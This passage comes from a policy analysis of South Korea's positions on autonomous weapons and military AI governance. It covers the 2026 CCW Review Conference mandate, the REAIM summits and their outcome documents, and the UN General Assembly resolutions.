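In September both terms went into the report, which treats control and human judgement as necessary for compliance with the law. The United States praised the result as a critical advance in collective thinking. Italy explained that nearly everyone could accept the wording because it lets people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". An officer who sets the search area and the time limit before launch could claim to exercise control indirectly. The report's wording is stronger than South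 Korea's 2024 statement that human involvement was not necessarily required, but the word "indirectly" makes the two compatible. South Korea welcomed the report as a "remarkable milestone", according to the transcript of the general debate in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). The record does not show which wording South Korea had argued for.

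### What South Korea asked for next

South Korea spoke twice on autonomous weapons at the preparatory meeting, which opened days after the group finished. In the general debate it asked that talks stay within the CCW. It also supported the full participation of all observers, including civil society, on the same day that Russia demanded tighter limits on what NGOs could say.

In its second statement, on the future mandate, South Korea stressed "the importance of bringing all major states into the process" so that the work would stay practical, effective and unified. It warned that competing efforts to write norms would undermine one another. It hoped for a "mutually acceptable outcome on the modalities for future discussions" but did not ask for negotiations.

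Other governments that favoured the CCW were open to negotiating a treaty there. South Africa, like South Korea, warned about fragmentation and called the convention the most appropriate framework, but it wanted a clear negotiating mandate. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument inside the CCW. France was willing to negotiate one, but was equally willing to accept less if consensus required it. Preferring the CCW therefore does not prove that a government opposes a treaty, and South Korea's praise of the expert group cannot be read as opposition to one.

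South Korea also did not reject a binding instrument outright in its 2024 submission, its 2024 and 2025 papers or its September 2026 statements, but it has declined to commit itself. That distinguishes it from Russia, which repeated in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and from the United States, which soon proposed a non-binding document. The distinction has had little practical effect so far, because governments that merely do not object to a treaty are not enough to pass one by consensus. Seoul could still support a protocol later without contradicting these documents.

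### The Review Conference of November 2026

According to 日本時事新聞, the parties had three main options when the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued that states could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others wanted a draft protocol within a year, after 25 days of negotiation in 2027. A third proposal, between these two, would have produced a protocol by 2028.

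The middle option had strong backing. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporting states at the conference's halfway point. But Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day, and by Thursday evening delegations had put square brackets around all the operative parts of the text to mark disagreement.

According to Løvold's account of the closed-door talks that followed, a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen on Friday, although few people seemed to know what that was. The wording changed to a protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. both were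 gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Under this mandate, the expert group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. It must now write the instrument itself rather than just its elements, and recommend its legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the September elements. 日本時事新聞 called the outcome a step forward, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The move from elements to an instrument is a real change, but the group must also adopt its recommendation by consensus. Russia or the United States can therefore block a recommendation for a protocol, and Austria can block one for a political declaration. The most likely result is a 2028 report that again leaves the legal form open.

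The public record does not show what South Korea argued for at the conference. The outcome closely matches its September requests: the work stays in the CCW, the major powers remain involved, and no state had to accept a treaty. Since the parties decided by consensus, South Korea did not block the result. It is not known whether it would have accepted the word "negotiate".

### The price of consensus

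Panama told the preparatory meeting that some parties were using consensus "as a power of a veto". This happened at the November conference, where a large majority wanted binding rules but one delegation that said it had no instructions to negotiate was able to remove the word. Løvold concludes that states serious about preventing harm will have to work outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did so to complete their treaties in 1997 and 2008, neither of which South Korea joined.

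That history can also support the opposing argument. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia, China and South Korea would leave out many of the armies most likely to use them. The United States told the preparatory meeting that the CCW has "all of the key countries" and the legal, military and technical experts the subject needs. The September report gives this argument some support, because the United States and Russia agreed to a text that requires human judgement and control, and a treaty drafted without them could not have secured that agreement.

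The major powers take part in the CCW, but they could accept a protocol by consensus and then decline to join it, in which case it would not bind them. South Korea calls the CCW the most appropriate forum, yet North Korea, the neighbour whose weapons worry it most, is not a party, and the CCW cannot make it negotiate.

The case for patience therefore depends on the hope that the powers now resisting binding rules will come to accept them, or that non-binding rules will change how their armies behave. Russia has not changed its position since 2024, and the United States has hardened its own by voting against the General Assembly's resolution. Governments that want a treaty soon have good reason to doubt that the CCW can produce one. South Korea has not asked for a treaty, so the delay harms it much less and lets it stay on good terms with its allies while keeping its options open.

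## The REAIM summits and the UN resolutions on military AI

South Korea has been much less reserved outside the CCW. It started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with the Netherlands, and since 2024 the two governments have also led resolutions on military AI in the UN General Assembly. In these talks, South Korea has openly argued that binding rules would be premature, something it has avoided saying about autonomous weapons.

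### A wider subject and a wider guest list

The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023. Companies, academics and campaign groups took part alongside governments, as they have at each summit since. They can organise sessions and declare support for the outcome document, but ministers settle its text.

REAIM covers every military use of AI, including many outside the mandate of the expert group in Geneva. For example, Klare (2026) notes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that US forces used software called the Maven Smart System to help identify targets during the air strikes on Iran in early 2026. Such a decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each target, however little time the officer has to check its suggestions. REAIM does cover it, along with the use of AI in logistics, intelligence analysis and cyber operations.

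More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's "Call to Action", according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS. The United States also used the meeting to launch the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. South Korea endorsed the declaration, which had 54 supporters by September 2024. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) describes it as a non-binding list of ten measures and six commitments. The declaration calls for personnel to exercise "appropriate care" and avoids both "meaningful human control" and the American alternative, "appropriate human judgment".

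West also writes that the declaration was meant to shift discussion towards good practice and away from whether to ban autonomous weapons or write new law for them. The declaration led to a plenary meeting and several working groups, but the process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The summits were left to continue much of the same work without the US, their most powerful backer.

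### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, chaired a ministerial roundtable of more than 90 states, according to the foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). A Reuters report by Lee, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, puts the number at 96. The summit also had 47 breakout sessions. South Korean companies demonstrated military AI in the hotel lobby, and the foreign ministry noted with approval that they could promote their products to visitors from around the world.

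At the close, 61 states, including the United States, supported the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. China attended but did not endorse it, and neither did roughly a third of the governments present.

### What the Blueprint contains

The Blueprint, which appears in full in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has twenty numbered paragraphs in three parts. The first part, on peace and security, lists benefits before risks: AI may make attacks more precise, help protect civilians and make arms control easier to verify, but it may also malfunction, carry biases from its data, feed an arms race or lower the threshold for conflict. Paragraph 4 names weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as uses that deserve particular attention, but it sets no limits on any of them.

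The firmest sentence in the document is in paragraph 5, which calls it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. This was the main reason China objected, according to Just Security. The origin of the wording may have added to the objection. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that the United States, France and the United Kingdom had made the same commitment in nearly identical words in 2022, so China was being asked to sign a formula that three other nuclear powers had written. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so the sentence did not constrain its own forces.

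The Blueprint's second part, on responsible use, is closest to the argument in Geneva. Paragraph 9 repeats the 2019 guiding principle on human responsibility. It also calls for "appropriate human involvement" in the development, deployment and use of military AI, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". Four months earlier, South Korea had told the UN that some human involvement was not necessarily required to comply with IHL. The Blueprint goes further by treating human involvement as something to maintain in every case, but the word "appropriate" lets each army decide how much is enough.

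Under the Blueprint, an army that buys software to rank buildings as possible targets should test the software and guard against biased data, and the analyst who receives the ranking should be able to understand and trace it. The Blueprint does not set a minimum time for checking a target or an acceptable error rate. States should develop "effective legal review procedures", but they do not have to show anyone the results.

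Paragraph 12 of the Blueprint provides that work on responsible AI should not hamper research, development, experimentation and innovation. The 2019 principles protect only peaceful uses of the technology, but the Blueprint has no such limit, so its protection extends to military research. This suits South Korea, which exports arms and is short of soldiers.

The third part, on future governance, calls for a shared understanding of the technology, help for developing countries and further discussion of how armies collect, store and delete data. It also asks for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach", wording close to South Korea's in Geneva. Paragraph 19 lists the other forums, including the expert group and the Political Declaration, and stresses that they should complement each other.

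The Blueprint is not legally binding, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), although it has no clause on its legal status. It closes with "We invite states to join". Three paragraphs begin with the word "Commit", but they commit states only to further discussion, cooperation on capacity-building and continued dialogue.

### From the summit to the General Assembly

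The Netherlands and South Korea brought the subject to the UN General Assembly within weeks. The First Committee adopted their resolution on 6 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain*, and it became resolution 79/239. It asked the Secretary-General to collect and report on the views of governments and civil society. The United States voted for it.

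South Korea's 2025 reply is the clearest statement of its views on military AI. The reply's six principles repeat paragraph 9 of the Blueprint almost word for word. South Korea expects AI to help commanders tell combatants from civilians, monitor ceasefires and detect signs of chemical or biological weapons, and it mentions a pilot project to make a peacekeeping camp of its Hanbit unit safer. It also concedes that operators may rely too heavily on systems whose workings they cannot see. It cites a defence data and AI committee set up in 2024 and an AI policy team formed in 2025. In an April 2025 speech, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Sangjin KIM*, Kim (2025) called emerging technologies "inherently value-neutral", meaning that their effects depend on how people use them.

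The Republic of Korea wrote in its submission that it would be "premature" to establish "legally binding instruments or norms" without a common understanding of what responsible military AI is. It added that overly restrictive discussions might stifle innovation. This is closer to the usual summary of South Korea's position than anything it has submitted on autonomous weapons. But the submission expressly covers areas other than autonomous weapons, as resolution 79/239 had invited, so quoting it as a rejection of a CCW protocol would be a mistake.

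The argument is somewhat persuasive for a subject this broad, because a treaty that covered both supply software and targeting software would have to be very vague or very long. It is less persuasive for narrower uses, such as nuclear command, where 61 states had already agreed on a sentence that could go into a treaty. South Korea also gives no test for when understanding would be sufficient, so a government could repeat the argument indefinitely.

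The second resolution, in November 2025, was more contentious. The Secretary-General had recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, but the sponsors asked only for a three-day informal meeting in Geneva. The First Committee approved the resolution by 166 votes to 5. The United States now voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It objected that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly vote was 167 to 5, with five abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

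South Korea thus led a text that both the United States, its main ally, and North Korea, its main enemy, rejected. Deference to the United States cannot fully explain South Korea's preference for voluntary measures, since it kept that preference after the United States had come to oppose even holding a meeting.

### Fewer signatures in A Coruña

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, with South Korea among the co-hosts. Of the 85 countries that attended, only 35 signed the outcome document on the day, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Others joined later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries, including South Korea but not the United States or China.

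| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 later | No | No |

The change in US policy is the most obvious reason for the fall. Just Security points to a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that would replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are missing from the list of signatories, which fits that account. All four rely heavily on American protection against Russia, and all had joined South Korea and the United States in sponsoring the draft articles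 in Geneva. RSIS adds that the summit took place months later than planned and lost momentum.

The content may have mattered too, because a defence ministry can more easily endorse a principle than a list of procedures, even voluntary ones, that someone may later ask about. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) is more practical than the Blueprint. It recommends that armies train operators before they use a system, keep audit trails, report incidents and carry out legal reviews, and it suggests that each government appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". It also warns that testing methods may not keep up with artificial general intelligence. The measures are voluntary, and governments need to share their policies only where that is "consistent with national security".

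The new text is weaker in two places than the one agreed in Seoul. It says decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", but no longer mentions human control over the use of force. It also omits the sentence on nuclear weapons. RSIS finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. China still stayed away, which suggests that the nuclear sentence was not its only objection, or at least that removing it was no longer enough.

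Some observers blame the UN resolutions for drawing governments away from the summits. RSIS calls this misleading because the same two countries sponsor both. This shows the sponsors did not intend the two to compete, but a foreign ministry with few staff could still decide that a UN meeting made the summit unnecessary.

### A supplement to a treaty, or a substitute?

One criticism of REAIM is that it produces documents but little action. After three summits, binding rules are still a "pipe dream", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Ermert's (2026) report on the A Coruña meeting. Just Security found the Blueprint "light" on how to carry out its recommendations. An expert commission set up by the Dutch government proposed a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts, but RSIS notes that the third summit took up none of these. States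 do not have to report what they have done since signing, so it is very hard to tell whether any army behaves differently as a result.

The other complaint is that voluntary talks take time and attention from a treaty on autonomous weapons. If West is right, this is close to the purpose of the Political Declaration. There is less evidence that REAIM does this. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The next day, 171 supported the third Dutch and South Korean resolution, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. Most governments evidently see no conflict between the two. Austria, which leads the campaign for a treaty at the UN, also endorsed the A Coruña text.

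However, voting for a resolution takes little effort, and diplomats' time is limited. Before the third summit, Just Security predicted that if the CCW failed to agree on full treaty negotiations, there would be loud calls to move them to the General Assembly, and states would then be unlikely to accept a second formal process on military AI. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the CCW conference of November 2026 left open whether future rules will be binding. South Korea has asked other states not to start a treaty process outside the CCW, and it may soon have to defend its own UN process against one.

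The hosts defend the summits by pointing to who takes part. Private companies develop much of the technology, and South Korea argues that rules written without them would be poor. It calls the summits an "incubator" in which governments and experts can test ideas before taking them to the UN, and it has used them that way. The Blueprint's principles went into its submission, and the resolutions brought the subject before many states that had never endorsed a REAIM text. Kenya's role as co-host and the regional consultations also brought in governments with little influence in Geneva. This is a fair defence of the summits as a place to prepare rules, but it is weaker evidence that rules will follow, since South Korea itself thinks binding ones are premature.

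Progress at the UN has been slow. At the three-day meeting in June 2026, which the United States did not attend, proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia opposed anything binding, and the participants agreed on little beyond holding further talks. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering next steps for the General Assembly. The October resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, had seen the June meeting as a chance to merge existing initiatives into one UN forum, though they doubted that the great powers would cooperate. The future of the REAIM summits is less certain, since the A Coruña meeting ended without naming a host for a fourth.
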